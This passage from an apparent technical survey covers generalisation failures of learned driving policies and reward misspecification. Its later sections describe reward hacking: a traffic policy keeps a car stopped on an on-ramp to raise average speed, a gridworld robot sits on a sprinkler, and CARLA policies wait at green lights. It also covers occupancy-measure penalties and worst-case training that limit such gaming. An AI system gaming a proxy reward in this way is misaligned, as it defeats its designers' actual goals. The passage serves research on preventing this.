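A related error in imitation learning is causal confusion, in which the policy treats something that accompanies or follows the expert's action as its cause. Suppose the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian for two seconds, at 10 decisions per second, the light is already on for 19 of the 20 decisions. A network can predict nearly all of the braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian. When this policy drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the policy never starts braking. Giving an imitating policy more information can therefore make it worse, even if the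 information is accurate.

In the copycat problem, the misleading cue is the previous action, which a network can often infer from the car's speed or recent positions. An expert who waits 30 seconds at a red light and then pulls away makes 300 decisions, and all but the last repeat the one before. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the expert 99.7% of the time in open-loop evaluation but never leaves the light in closed-loop evaluation.

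Reinforcement learning makes a policy somewhat less likely to rely on the brake light or the previous action, because the policy drives during training and gets little reward if it never brakes or never pulls away. But if cones mark every blocked lane in training, reinforcement learning does nothing to discourage the policy from relying on them.

### More maps in MetaDrive

When Li and colleagues introduced the MetaDrive simulator in 2021, they tested how the number of training maps affects driving on new maps. MetaDrive builds a map by giving each new road block random dimensions and attaching it to a free end of the existing road. If the block overlaps the road, the simulator tries another, and after too many failures it removes the previous block and continues from there.

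The policy received 240 distance readings from all around the car, the car's speed and heading, and the positions of the next checkpoints on its route. It drove among IDM cars, controlling steering, acceleration and braking directly. The reward increased with progress and speed, with a bonus of 10 for reaching the destination and a penalty of 5 for crashing or leaving the road. The researchers trained policies with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that reuses stored experience and encourages varied actions. They repeated each experiment five times.

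Policies trained on a single map did much worse on held-out maps than on the training map. As the number of training maps grew, the success rate on held-out maps kept rising, and the policies crashed and left the road much less often. With enough training maps, they did about as well on held-out maps as on the maps they were trained on.

The held-out maps came from the same generator as the training maps, with the same block types and kind of traffic. The policies had therefore learned to handle new combinations of familiar parts rather than just memorising routes. These results do not show how they would handle a kind of road that the generator never builds.

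### Designed scenarios and free-flowing traffic

A car can drive on a motorway for a long time without anyone cutting in, so a policy that trains in ordinary traffic gets little practice with cut-ins. In *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared training in ordinary traffic with training in scenarios designed to produce particular interactions.

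One study used two training sets built in a motorway simulator. The free-flowing set had 834 scenarios with random traffic density, speeds and driving habits. The designed set had 783 scenarios of 24 types, such as changing lane between two cars or responding when the car ahead brakes. The other vehicles used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and a similar rule for changing lanes.

The researchers trained two planners on each set. One uses a simplified version of Rainbow, an extension of DQN. The other, their own TRAVL, learns from imagined trajectories as well as those the car drove. Both planners choose among about 10,000 trajectories by estimating the value of each. A run passes if the car achieves its goal without colliding or speeding.

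| Planner and training set | Free-flowing test: passed | Free-flowing test: collided | Designed test: passed | Designed test: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, free-flowing | 78.3% | 19.8% | 45.3% | 22.8% |
| Rainbow, designed | 88.5% | 10.4% | 81.5% | 4.8% |
| TRAVL, free-flowing | 78.4% | 19.8% | 69.6% | 17.7% |
| TRAVL, designed | 90.3% | 8.9% | 86.5% | 2.6% |

Training on designed scenarios roughly halved the collision rate even in free-flowing traffic, which the free-flowing training set resembled more closely. TRAVL covered less distance in that test after designed training (172 metres compared with 229), so some of its improvement may have come from driving more cautiously. Rainbow's distance rose from 146 to 231 metres, so caution does not explain its improvement.

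The researchers then increased the number of scenario variations while keeping total simulated driving constant. The pass rate and distance covered soon levelled off, but the safety measures kept improving. If a test records only whether the car reaches its goal, a policy could therefore appear to have trained on enough variety when more would still prevent collisions.

TRAVL passed 73.8% of the designed tests when only the roads varied in training, 87.2% when only the other drivers' behaviour varied, and 86.5% when both varied. The last two results differ by about two of the 256 test scenarios. Road layout may matter less for TRAVL than for some other policies, because TRAVL's candidate trajectories already follow the lanes and it does not have to learn to steer round bends. The MetaDrive policies did have to learn this, which may be why additional maps helped them so much.

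In the designed tests, Zhang and colleagues held out particular combinations of speeds, distances and other settings, but not whole types of scenario. A policy tested on cut-ins, for example, had also trained on cut-ins. The results show that variety helps with new versions of known situations, but not whether it helps with new types of situation.

### Pairs of routes in Fail2Drive

Most tests in CARLA have the same limitation, because they reuse the objects and scenario types from training. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) adds 17 new classes of scenario to the simulator and 100 pairs of short routes. The two routes in each pair have the same location, road and traffic settings. One contains a standard CARLA scenario or no special event, and the other adds a single unfamiliar change.

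The new scenarios fall into four categories. Robustness scenarios contain things the car should ignore, such as roadworks beside the road or a picture of a child on a bus stop. In lateral scenarios, the car has to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle or an oddly parked vehicle. In longitudinal scenarios, it has to slow down or stop for something such as an animal or a partly covered stop sign. Behaviour scenarios require actions that CARLA's training scenarios rarely demonstrate, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or staying behind people walking in the lane.

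The benchmark reports two measures. The driving score $D$ multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. The success rate $S$ is the share of routes completed without any violation. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{HM} = \frac{2DS}{D+S}$$

This is 0 whenever the success rate is 0, even if the car drove most of the route. The researchers tested seven learned models and one rule-based planner, PDMLite-F2D, three times each.

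| Model | Input | Success, familiar | Success, shifted | Combined, familiar | Combined, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 1 camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 30.3 | 27.5 |
| UniAD | 6 cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 41.2 | 33.9 |
| Orion | 6 cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| HiP-AD | 6 cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 72.4 | 61.5 |
| SimLingo | 1 camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | camera and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% | 80.8 | 67.5 |
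| PlanT 2.0 | object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | simulator state | 97.0% | 95.3% | 96.3 | 94.6 |

On average, the seven learned models lost 22.8% of their success rate, or about 15 percentage points. A small loss does not make a model robust, since Orion lost the least but succeeded on only 46% of the shifted routes, fewer than any of the four strongest models (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0).

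The next table gives those four models' combined scores on the shifted routes, with the change from the familiar routes in brackets.

| Model | Robustness | Longitudinal | Lateral | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 42.6 (−46.6%) |
| SimLingo | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) |
| TransFuser++ | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) |
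| PlanT 2.0 | 82.9 (−13.7%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |

The average loss was 53.6% in the behaviour category. In its most extreme scenario, a wall stands across the road, usually with a large photograph of a road printed on it. The car should stop and wait for the wall to disappear after 60 seconds. All four models' scores fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photograph. TransFuser++ also failed, even though its laser scanner measures distance, which a printed photograph does not change.

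When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the road, TransFuser++'s performance fell by 26.7% and PlanT 2.0's by 69.5%. In one such scene, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle in front of it but still planned to continue at full speed. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7 when people were walking in its lane, and it had collisions in 87% of runs. SimLingo can also describe its driving in words, and these descriptions often mentioned following a car or cyclist that was not there.

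The behaviour results exaggerate the effect of unfamiliarity. For the wall, the blocked road and the people in the lane, the familiar route in the pair has no special event, so the shifted route is harder as well as less familiar. Even a policy that had practised waiting at blocked roads might do worse on a blocked road than on an open one.

The lateral pairs are a fairer comparison because both routes require the car to avoid an obstacle, and the average loss on them was 33.6%. When the researchers removed the main warning sign from the roadworks, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33.2 to 0. Similar changes reduced SimLingo's score only from 75.7 to 56.1, so the models did not all depend on the same cue. With entirely unfamiliar obstacles, none of the four models scored above 23.

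The models coped better with changes that only required them to slow down or stop, losing 7.2% on average. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ recognised animals with long, visible legs, such as deer and zebras, more reliably than animals low to the ground. Stickers and snow on stop signs affected only SimLingo, which still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line.

PDMLite-F2D lost only 1.7%, but the researchers had extended the planner to handle the new scenarios, partly to check that every route was solvable. The result therefore does not show that hand-written rules generalise better than learned policies. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) later placed a vending machine at the edge of the lane, leaving enough room to pass, and the extended planner hit it in every run.

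### A planner that receives exact positions

PlanT 2.0 gets the position, size and speed of nearby objects, along with the road layout, from the simulator instead of from cameras or a laser scanner. Its score on Fail2Drive still fell from 86.4 to 64.8, the largest relative loss of the seven, which suggests that poor perception does not explain the whole generalisation gap.

However, the planner's input is incomplete. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a version that receives static objects only from roadworks scenarios and pedestrians only while they are moving. If the planner used the same filter in Fail2Drive, a group of pedestrians that paused in the lane would have disappeared from its input. The planner did swerve around a mailbox, so its input must have included at least some static objects from outside roadworks scenarios.

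The roadworks tests avoid this problem, because the planner's input normally includes both the warning sign and the cones. When the cones were removed and the large sign still blocked the lane, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0. It had the sign's exact position but did not treat the sign as an obstacle.

The same researchers had already found this weakness by editing the planner's input and observing how its planned path changed. When they moved the roadworks into the opposite lane or off the road, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they removed the cones, it planned to drive straight into the sign. The planner was strong in familiar conditions, scoring 92.4 on CARLA's Bench2Drive benchmark, compared with 97.0 for the expert that supplied its training data.

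Other edits revealed causal confusion, in which the planner had learned to treat the car's angle, a result of the expert's decision to pass, as evidence that passing was safe. The expert pulls out to pass an obstacle only when there is no oncoming traffic, and the training data include only successful runs, so the way is almost always clear in the data when the car is already at an angle to its lane. The researchers turned the ego vehicle by hand in four scenes where oncoming traffic made passing unsafe. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving.

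The researchers left the ego vehicle's speed out of the input because adding it reduced performance, which they attribute to causal confusion. But without this input, the planner seems to estimate the car's speed from the speed limit. As the limit rose from 50 to 120 km/h, the planned stopping point moved closer to a crossing pedestrian, as if the car were travelling faster and needed more room to brake. A car moving slowly could then brake too little or even accelerate.

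PlanT 2.0 learned another shortcut from how CARLA stages its events. In one scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. The row of parked cars looks the same each time, so the planner learned to slow down before the car moved. CARLA times the event by the ego vehicle's speed, so slowing down early delays it. The ego vehicle therefore got closer to the parked car than it ever had in training. At less than 6 metres, the planner no longer predicted that the car would pull out and planned to drive at 36 km/h, causing a collision. An open-loop test would have missed this, because the recorded vehicle would have kept its distance.

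The expert's driving was also too uniform. It changed lanes along nearly the same path every time, so the planner could not turn more sharply when it started closer to an obstacle. The expert passed obstacles with little room to spare, so small errors in the planner's imitation caused side-swipes. The training data contained no collisions, so after a crash the planner often kept accelerating.

Gerstenecker and colleagues examined selected scenes, so their analysis does not show how often each error occurs in ordinary driving. They proposed more varied obstacles and expert behaviour as remedies but left testing these to later work.

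### Experts that see more than their learners

A learner can also pick up the wrong cue because the expert acts on information that the learner does not have. Suppose pedestrians are hidden behind 10 of 100 parked vans. An expert with access to the simulator's state brakes for those 10 and passes the other 90 at full speed. All the vans look alike in the learner's camera images, so a network that chooses the expert's most common action passes all 100 at full speed and may hit the pedestrians. A careful driver with the same view would slow down for every van, but the expert's recordings contain no example of this.

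*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) identifies three such differences between expert and learner in CARLA. The expert sees hidden road users, and it knows everyone's exact speed and acceleration, so it can drive safely with small margins. It also follows a detailed route, while the learner receives only the next target point, which is often far away.

To reduce the first two differences, they changed a widely used rule-based expert. Their version, LEAD, ignores pedestrians and vehicles outside the learner's camera view. It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, brakes for visible hazards nearby even when it does not predict a collision, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when turning. They then trained the same TransFuser++ network on the same amount of data from each expert. Using LEAD's data instead of the original expert's raised the driving score from 22.5 to 34.1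 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about 2 km each, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on the much shorter Bench2Drive routes.

The new and old experts both scored 73 on Longest6 v2. The new expert's recordings produced a better learner because the learner's inputs showed the reasons for the expert's actions.

The third difference had encouraged another shortcut. If the target point lay in the next lane, the learner steered straight towards it and ignored the traffic in between. Nguyen and colleagues changed how the network processes the target point and also supplied the previous and following points. Together, these changes raised the Longest6 v2 score from 34.1 to 42.1. The final model, TransFuser v6, scored 62 with more data, additional sensors and a larger network.

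These gains came in towns that the learner had trained in. CARLA's Town13 is used to test driving on new roads, with 20 routes averaging 12.4 km. Penalties multiply over such long routes, so researchers use a normalised driving score that adjusts them for the distance driven. TransFuser v6 scored 14.7 when its training data included Town13 and 4.0 when they did not, a drop of nearly three quarters. Without Town13, it completed 40% of the average route instead of 72%. It still did better on the unfamiliar roads than the older TransFuser++, which scored 2.1 without Town13.

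PlanT 2.0 fell from 28.6 to 13.4 in the same comparison, so having exact object positions did not prevent a large loss on new roads either. Part of the loss may instead come from a less varied training set, because Town13 had supplied almost 40% of the training data and the researchers replaced those scenes by repeating others.

### How far variety has closed the gap

The clearest success is in MetaDrive, where training on enough generated maps removed most of the gap between performance on the training maps and on new maps from the same generator. But when Li and colleagues tested the same PPO policies in 100 scenes from the Waymo dataset, those trained on many generated maps did no better than those trained on few. They attribute this to the difference between generated and real scenes. The traffic also differed, with IDM cars on the generated maps and log replay in the Waymo scenes, so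 the experiment cannot show whether the roads or the traffic were responsible.

Success on the test scenes did rise as the researchers added more Waymo scenes to the training set, up to 1,000. In another experiment, they kept the training set at 100 scenes and varied the share that came from Waymo. A larger share led to more success on the Waymo test scenes.

Another kind of variety comes from the learner's own mistakes. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of DAgger to SimLingo in CARLA, with an expert that took over before or after a failure and was limited to what SimLingo could see. SimLingo's success rate on Fail2Drive's shifted routes rose from 55% to 66%, although the new training used none of the benchmark's scenarios. Its success rate also rose by 6.2 percentage points on Bench2Drive, so part of the improvement probably reflects better driving in general.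 The retrained model still failed on about a third of the shifted routes, while the original model had failed on about a fifth of the familiar ones.

None of these experiments trained a policy on many kinds of obstacle and then tested it on kinds that were not in its training. Such a test could show whether a policy trained on varied obstacles learns to avoid anything that blocks its lane, or only the kinds it was trained on.

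## When the reward only approximates good driving

On the toy road, the reward covered everything that mattered, so the policy with the highest return was by definition the best. Nobody can write a reward that complete for traffic. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that a reward for a self-driving car would have to cover arrival time, comfort, traffic law and other things that are hard to measure, and then weigh them against each other.

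Designers train driving policies on a proxy reward, which only approximates what they want. A policy may therefore learn to do what the proxy rewards and still drive badly, even on roads and in traffic like those it was trained on.

### Cars that block the on-ramp

The clearest example is a task in Flow, a traffic framework based on SUMO, where cars on an on-ramp have to merge onto a busy motorway. The policy sets the acceleration of a few vehicles, and IDM drives the rest. The policy is meant to improve the flow of traffic as a whole, not to bring one ego vehicle to its destination.

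The true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, mainly favours short average journey times. The proxy replaces journey time with the average speed of all vehicles. This is sensible in ordinary driving, where faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. But a policy trained on the proxy keeps one of its cars stopped on the on-ramp, so the motorway traffic no longer has to make room for merging cars.

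Suppose the proxy reward is average speed, and there are eight cars on the motorway and two on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge and everyone drives at 15 m/s, the average is 15 m/s. If the first ramp car stops and blocks the second, neither ever arrives, but the motorway cars speed up to 25 m/s and the average is $(8 \times 25 + 2 \times 0)/10 = 20$ m/s, a third higher than when everyone merges.

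Laidlaw and colleagues took this task from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who varied network size, training length, action precision and observation noise to study how such failures depend on a policy's abilities. More capable policies often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once ability passed a threshold. Tests with a small network or a short training run can therefore fail to reveal a flawed reward.

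The gridworld counterpart is one of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small environments from 2017 that each isolate one safety problem. A robot moves around a grid watering tomatoes, and the true reward depends on how many are watered. The proxy reward also rewards the robot for standing in one cell, a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. A policy trained on the proxy goes to the sprinkler and neglects the plants.

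*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) classifies the errors in the two proxies using the categories of Pan and colleagues. The traffic proxy measures the wrong quantity (an "ontological" error), while the tomato proxy goes wrong in a limited part of the environment (a "scope" error). A third category, misweighting, covers proxies that include everything relevant but weight it badly.

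### A definition of reward hacking

Some rewards are too bad to count as proxies. A car trained to maximise journey time would also drive badly, but only because its designer chose the wrong reward. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the designer had reason to think the reward was sensible.

Their definition uses the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less:

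$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Bigr]$$

The shares add up to 1. A policy's average reward $J(\pi,R)$ is then the sum of $\mu_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$ over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average reward under any reward function.

A reward $\tilde R$ is a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a positive correlation $r$ across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for $\tilde R$ earns less true reward than the base policy:

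$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$$

A mediocre result counts as reward hacking only if it is worse than the base policy's. The definition also allows the two rewards to disagree completely in situations the base policy never reaches. Human drivers rarely stop permanently on an on-ramp, so such stops have almost no effect on the correlation between average speed and journey time.

Both tasks meet the definition. In traffic, the base policy was a network that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to imitate IDM, and its true reward was −2,280. Training on the proxy alone reduced this to −57,380. In the gridworld, the base policy was trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added to leave room for improvement. Its true reward was 5.86, compared with 2.35 for the policy trained on the proxy.

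### How far a policy can safely move

If the correlation breaks down in situations the base policy rarely visits, training can penalise the policy for going there. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a bound that says how large the penalty should be:

$$g \ge \frac{\tilde g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r}$$

Here $g$ is the gain in true reward over the base policy and $\tilde g$ is the gain in proxy reward, both in standard deviations under the base policy. The term subtracted from $\tilde g$ penalizes the χ² divergence between the new policy's occupancy measure and the base policy's. This divergence is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}} - 1$ over the situations the new policy visits, so it grows quickly if the new policy spends time where the base policy rarely goes.

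Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation. If the divergence is 1.5, the true reward must have risen by at least $1.25 \times (1 - 0.6\sqrt{1.5}) \approx 0.33$ standard deviations. If the same gain required a divergence of 4, the bound would be −0.25, which no longer rules out a loss. With a correlation of 0.5, the bound would be negative even at a divergence of 1.5.

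The bound applies only to policies that do only things the base policy has some chance of doing. It also doesn't guarantee an improvement. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed an environment where a better policy exists but no policy raises the bound above zero.

### Changed actions and changed states

Chatbot training usually applies a simpler penalty, which compares the new policy's action probabilities with the base policy's in each state. In driving, a small change in actions can greatly change where the car spends its time.

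Suppose a moving car on the ramp has a 1% chance of stopping for good at each step under the base policy, and a new policy raises this to 2%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the car is moving for about 50% of the discounted time under the base policy and 34% under the new one. The χ² divergence between the two policies' action distributions, averaged over the run, is about 0.003. The divergence between their state distributions is about 0.11, more than 30 times as large.

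Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that penalties on actions cannot guarantee safety in general. For almost any such penalty, however strong, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised proxy reward but earns less true reward than the base policy. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, smaller and smaller changes in the actions can produce the same shift in the states.

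Occupancy measures are harder to work with, because a traffic simulator has too many states to list. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) estimates them instead. In each round, it collects runs from the current policy and the base policy, then trains a second network to tell the two apart. The network's output is used to estimate how many times more often the current policy visits each state than the base policy does. ORPO subtracts a penalty based on this ratio from the proxy reward, then updates the policy with PPO.

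The choice of divergence also matters, because the χ² divergence penalizes visits to situations that are very rare under the base policy much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If the policy visits a situation 100 times as often as the base policy does, that situation contributes 99 to the average that defines the χ² divergence, but only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ to the one that defines the KL divergence.

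### The same penalties in a gridworld and in traffic

The researchers tested penalties on actions, states and state-action pairs, with both divergences. They ran the same methods in both environments, so the results show whether the methods' ranking in the gridworld also holds in traffic.

The raw rewards in the gridworld and traffic have different scales. To compare them, we divide each policy's improvement over the base policy by the improvement from training directly on the true reward. A share of 0 means no improvement, and a share of 1 means the policy is as good as one trained on the true reward. The true-reward policy scored 8.54 in the gridworld and −930 in traffic, so its improvements over the base policy are $8.54 - 5.86 = 2.68$ and, in thousands, $-0.93 + 2.28 = 1.35$. The table gives median true rewards, with traffic in thousands.

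| Penalty | Gridworld: true reward | Gridworld: share | Traffic: true reward | Traffic: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, χ² | 6.24 | 0.38/2.68 = 0.14 | −1.29 | 0.99/1.35 = 0.73 |
| States, χ² | 9.07 | 3.21/2.68 = 1.20 | −2.18 | 0.10/1.35 = 0.07 |
| State-action pairs, χ² | 9.17 | 3.31/2.68 = 1.24 | −1.15 | 1.13/1.35 = 0.84 |
| Actions, KL | 6.33 | 0.47/2.68 = 0.18 | −1.33 | 0.95/1.35 = 0.70 |
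| States, KL | 7.07 | 1.21/2.68 = 0.45 | −1.34 | 0.94/1.35 = 0.70 |
| State-action pairs, KL | 6.86 | 1.00/2.68 = 0.37 | −1.25 | 1.03/1.35 = 0.76 |
| None | 2.35 | −3.51/2.68 = −1.31 | −57.38 | −55.10/1.35 = −40.8 |

In the gridworld, the χ² penalties on states and on state-action pairs perform almost equally well. Their scores differ by 0.10, about the spread between training runs. In traffic, the penalty on state-action pairs is still the best of the six, but the penalty on states barely improves on the base policy. The χ² penalty on actions ranks last in the gridworld but third in traffic, so a researcher who used the gridworld to screen out weak methods would have rejected it.

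One possible reason is that the bound holds for states alone only if the rewards don't depend on the action. In traffic, both the true reward and the proxy include a term for acceleration, which is the action the policy chooses. This can't be the whole explanation, because the KL penalty on states reached a share of 0.70. But its results had a standard deviation of 22,600 around a median of −1,340, so at least one of the five runs must have gone badly wrong.

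With five training runs per method, the small differences in the table mean little. The gap between shares of 1.20 and 0.07 is much too large to dismiss, but the shares need careful interpretation. Two of the penalties exceeded the gridworld score of 8.54, which was meant as an upper limit, so training on the true reward had not found the best policy. Those penalties may have had an advantage because they kept the new policy close to a base policy that had learned from the true reward.

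The table also shows each method at its best penalty strength, which the researchers picked by looking at the true reward. A designer who has only the proxy can't do this. For the χ² penalties, the researchers tried seven strengths, from 1% to 100% of the proxy's standard deviation. In the gridworld, each of the three penalties beat the base policy at five of the seven strengths. In traffic, the penalty on state-action pairs beat it at four, the one on actions at two and the one on states at only one. So even when a method works in both environments, a designer has less room for error in choosing the penalty strength in traffic.

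The table does not always show the best choice for the KL penalties. The full gridworld results include a score of 7.62 for the penalty on states, which would raise its share from 0.45 to 0.66 but would not change the order of the six methods.

The two environments differ in more than complexity. The traffic policies started training as copies of the base policy, while Liu and colleagues, who repeated the set-up, initialized their gridworld policy randomly. The base policies also came from different sources, and the proxies contain different kinds of error. The comparison therefore shows that the ranking changed, but not whether continuous motion, the other cars or some other difference caused the change.

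### Training against the worst plausible reward

ORPO trusts one proxy and keeps the policy near familiar situations. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the true reward could be any function with correlation $r$ to the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With the proxy scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, their Max-Min method maximises

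$$r\,J(\pi,\tilde R) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}) - J(\pi,\tilde R)^2}$$

This bound is the exact minimum over all such rewards, so it is tighter than the earlier one. In the example with a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1.5, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.33 to 0.38 standard deviations.

Max-Min and ORPO were tested in the same gridworld and traffic task. A version of ORPO with a more thoroughly trained second network was also tested, because the original network got few updates and estimated the ratios poorly. The worst-case columns show the reward under the least favourable function, in standard deviations from the base policy. The traffic rewards are on a different scale from those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

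| Method | Gridworld: true reward | Gridworld: worst case | Traffic: true reward | Traffic: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 5.96 | 0 | −1,004 | 0 |
| ORPO | 9.10 | −1.51 | −666 | −19,600 |
| ORPO, better-trained network | 7.96 | −1.09 | −799 | −13,500 |
| Max-Min | 8.24 | −1.37 | −750 | −268 |

Max-Min improves on ORPO's worst case only slightly in the gridworld but by a factor of about 73 in traffic, where ORPO's policy spends some time in situations that are extremely rare under the base policy. ORPO earns a higher true reward in both environments. Training its second network properly made the worst case less severe, but it lowered the true reward and increased the training time in traffic from about 5 to 10 hours.

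The base policy's worst case is 0 by definition, so every trained policy in the table could be worse than the base policy under some reward with the assumed correlation. Max-Min reduces the possible damage, but the policies it produced here are not guaranteed to avoid reward hacking. The worst rewards may be implausible, since the method allows almost unlimited penalties in rare situations. Penalties are unlimited in situations the base policy never reached, and the table leaves those situations out.

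A variant of Max-Min considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. In traffic, its policy had a true reward of −675. Its worst case was 0.20 when the worst reward used only the quantities in the proxy, but −0.12 when that reward could use journey time instead of speed. The variant protects against wrong weights better than against quantities the designer forgot to measure. Liu and colleagues did not test it in the gridworld, because the tomato reward is hard to write as such a sum.

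Max-Min is also more sensitive to its settings in traffic than in the gridworld. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of the assumed correlation, from 0.1 to 0.9. Max-Min beat the base policy at five of them in the gridworld and at two in traffic. They chose the value with the best worst case. Unlike the choice in the earlier study, this doesn't require the true reward.

The gridworld results differ between the two studies. At a penalty strength of 0.05, Liu and colleagues measured a true reward of 0.46 for ORPO, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues had reported 7.99 for their χ² penalty on state-action pairs. Implementation details may matter as much as the choice of method, even in an environment this small.

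### Why detailed driving rewards stopped working

In the traffic task, the proxy was too crude, but designers of driving policies often add so many terms that the reward becomes hard to optimise. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) examined the reward of Roach, a popular planner for CARLA that is trained with PPO and receives objects and roads from the simulator instead of camera images. Roach's reward adds up separate terms for speed, position and orientation, and hand-written rules define the right value of each at every moment.

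Such detailed rewards, known as shaped rewards, give the policy feedback at every step. Researchers had earlier tried simpler schemes, such as rewarding forward speed and ending the run after a violation, but found that these worked only when there were no other road users. A reward that works on an empty road may therefore give too little guidance in traffic.

Policies can also exploit shaped rewards. At a red light, the right speed is zero, so a waiting car earns the full speed reward. If a light is red for 30 seconds out of every 40, a car that never moves has the right speed 75% of the time. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies sometimes learned to wait at green lights for the next red one. In many training runs, the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the final policies still approached green lights unusually slowly. Jaeger and colleagues did not compare these policies with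 a base policy, so it is unclear whether this behavior meets the strict definition of reward hacking, but the policies exploited a similar gap between the reward and the intended behavior.

The Roach reward also failed when the researchers increased the mini-batch size, the number of driving steps PPO uses for each network update. With 256 steps, policies trained on this reward averaged a driving score of 34 on Longest6 v2, the set of 36 CARLA routes. With 1,024 steps, the score fell to 2. On many routes the car did not move, since a stationary car can keep a perfect position and orientation and lose only the speed reward. By the end of training, the policies had started to accelerate but had not yet started to steer.

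A larger mini-batch averages out more of the random variation between updates. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that this variation had helped the policy escape poor habits. This failure differs from the blocked on-ramp, where the policy earned a high proxy reward by doing the wrong thing. Here, the policy got stuck before earning much of the available reward.

### One reward for completing the route

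Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a single source of reward, progress along the route:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ is 1 if the car obeys a soft rule, such as the speed limit, and smaller if it doesn't. A serious violation, such as a collision, ends the run. The final penalty $T$ is 1 if the car collides or runs a red light, and 0 otherwise.

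A whole route is worth at most 100 points, so a policy can't collect unlimited reward by waiting. A car that crashes halfway earns at most 50 points, minus a crash penalty of $T = 1$, and loses the chance to earn the other 50. The penalty has to be small because policies crash often early in training. A policy that completes 2% of the route before crashing earns up to 1 point, which is still better than standing still. If $T$ were 10, the same attempt would earn −8, and the policy would do better by not moving. For the same reason, soft factors that a policy can't avoid triggering early in training, such as those for comfort, must stay above zero.

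The reward formula doesn't prescribe how to drive, and a run that earns the maximum reward also gets a perfect driving score. But the driving score only approximates good driving, so the reward doesn't encourage any part of good driving that both the score and the extra penalties leave out.

The simple reward did worse than Roach's with mini-batches of 256 steps, scoring 21 to Roach's 34, but it scored 38 with mini-batches of 1,024 steps. A researcher who compared the rewards only at the usual setting would have chosen the wrong one for large-scale training.

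Large mini-batches let many simulators collect data in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 300 million steps and the mini-batch to 16,384. Training took a week on eight graphics processors. The driving score rose from 31 to 64, and the spread between training runs fell from 7 points to 2. The resulting planner, CaRL, scored 42 points higher than their reproduction of Roach and 57 higher than Think2Drive, another planner trained by reinforcement learning.

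The reward accounts for only part of these margins. Better PPO settings had already raised Roach from 22 to 33 points, and CaRL trained on far more data than earlier planners. At 1,024 steps, the simple reward was only 4 points ahead of Roach's best result in the comparison, so most of its benefit came from making larger training runs possible. The rule-based planner PDM-Lite still scored higher, at 73, but it gets the type of each upcoming scenario from the benchmark and has special rules for some of them.

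The same approach needed few changes for nuPlan, where training ran for 500 million steps. CaRL scored 91.3 on Val14 with log replay and 90.6 with reactive traffic. It beat DiffusionPlanner, the best earlier learned planner, by 1.7 and 7.9 points respectively and ran about ten times as fast. In reactive traffic, it scored 23 points higher than the self-play PPO planner that Distelzweig and colleagues tested. CaRL and the self-play planner trained in different traffic and with different rewards, so the reward is only one possible reason for the gap.

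## What naturalistic traffic data can and cannot test

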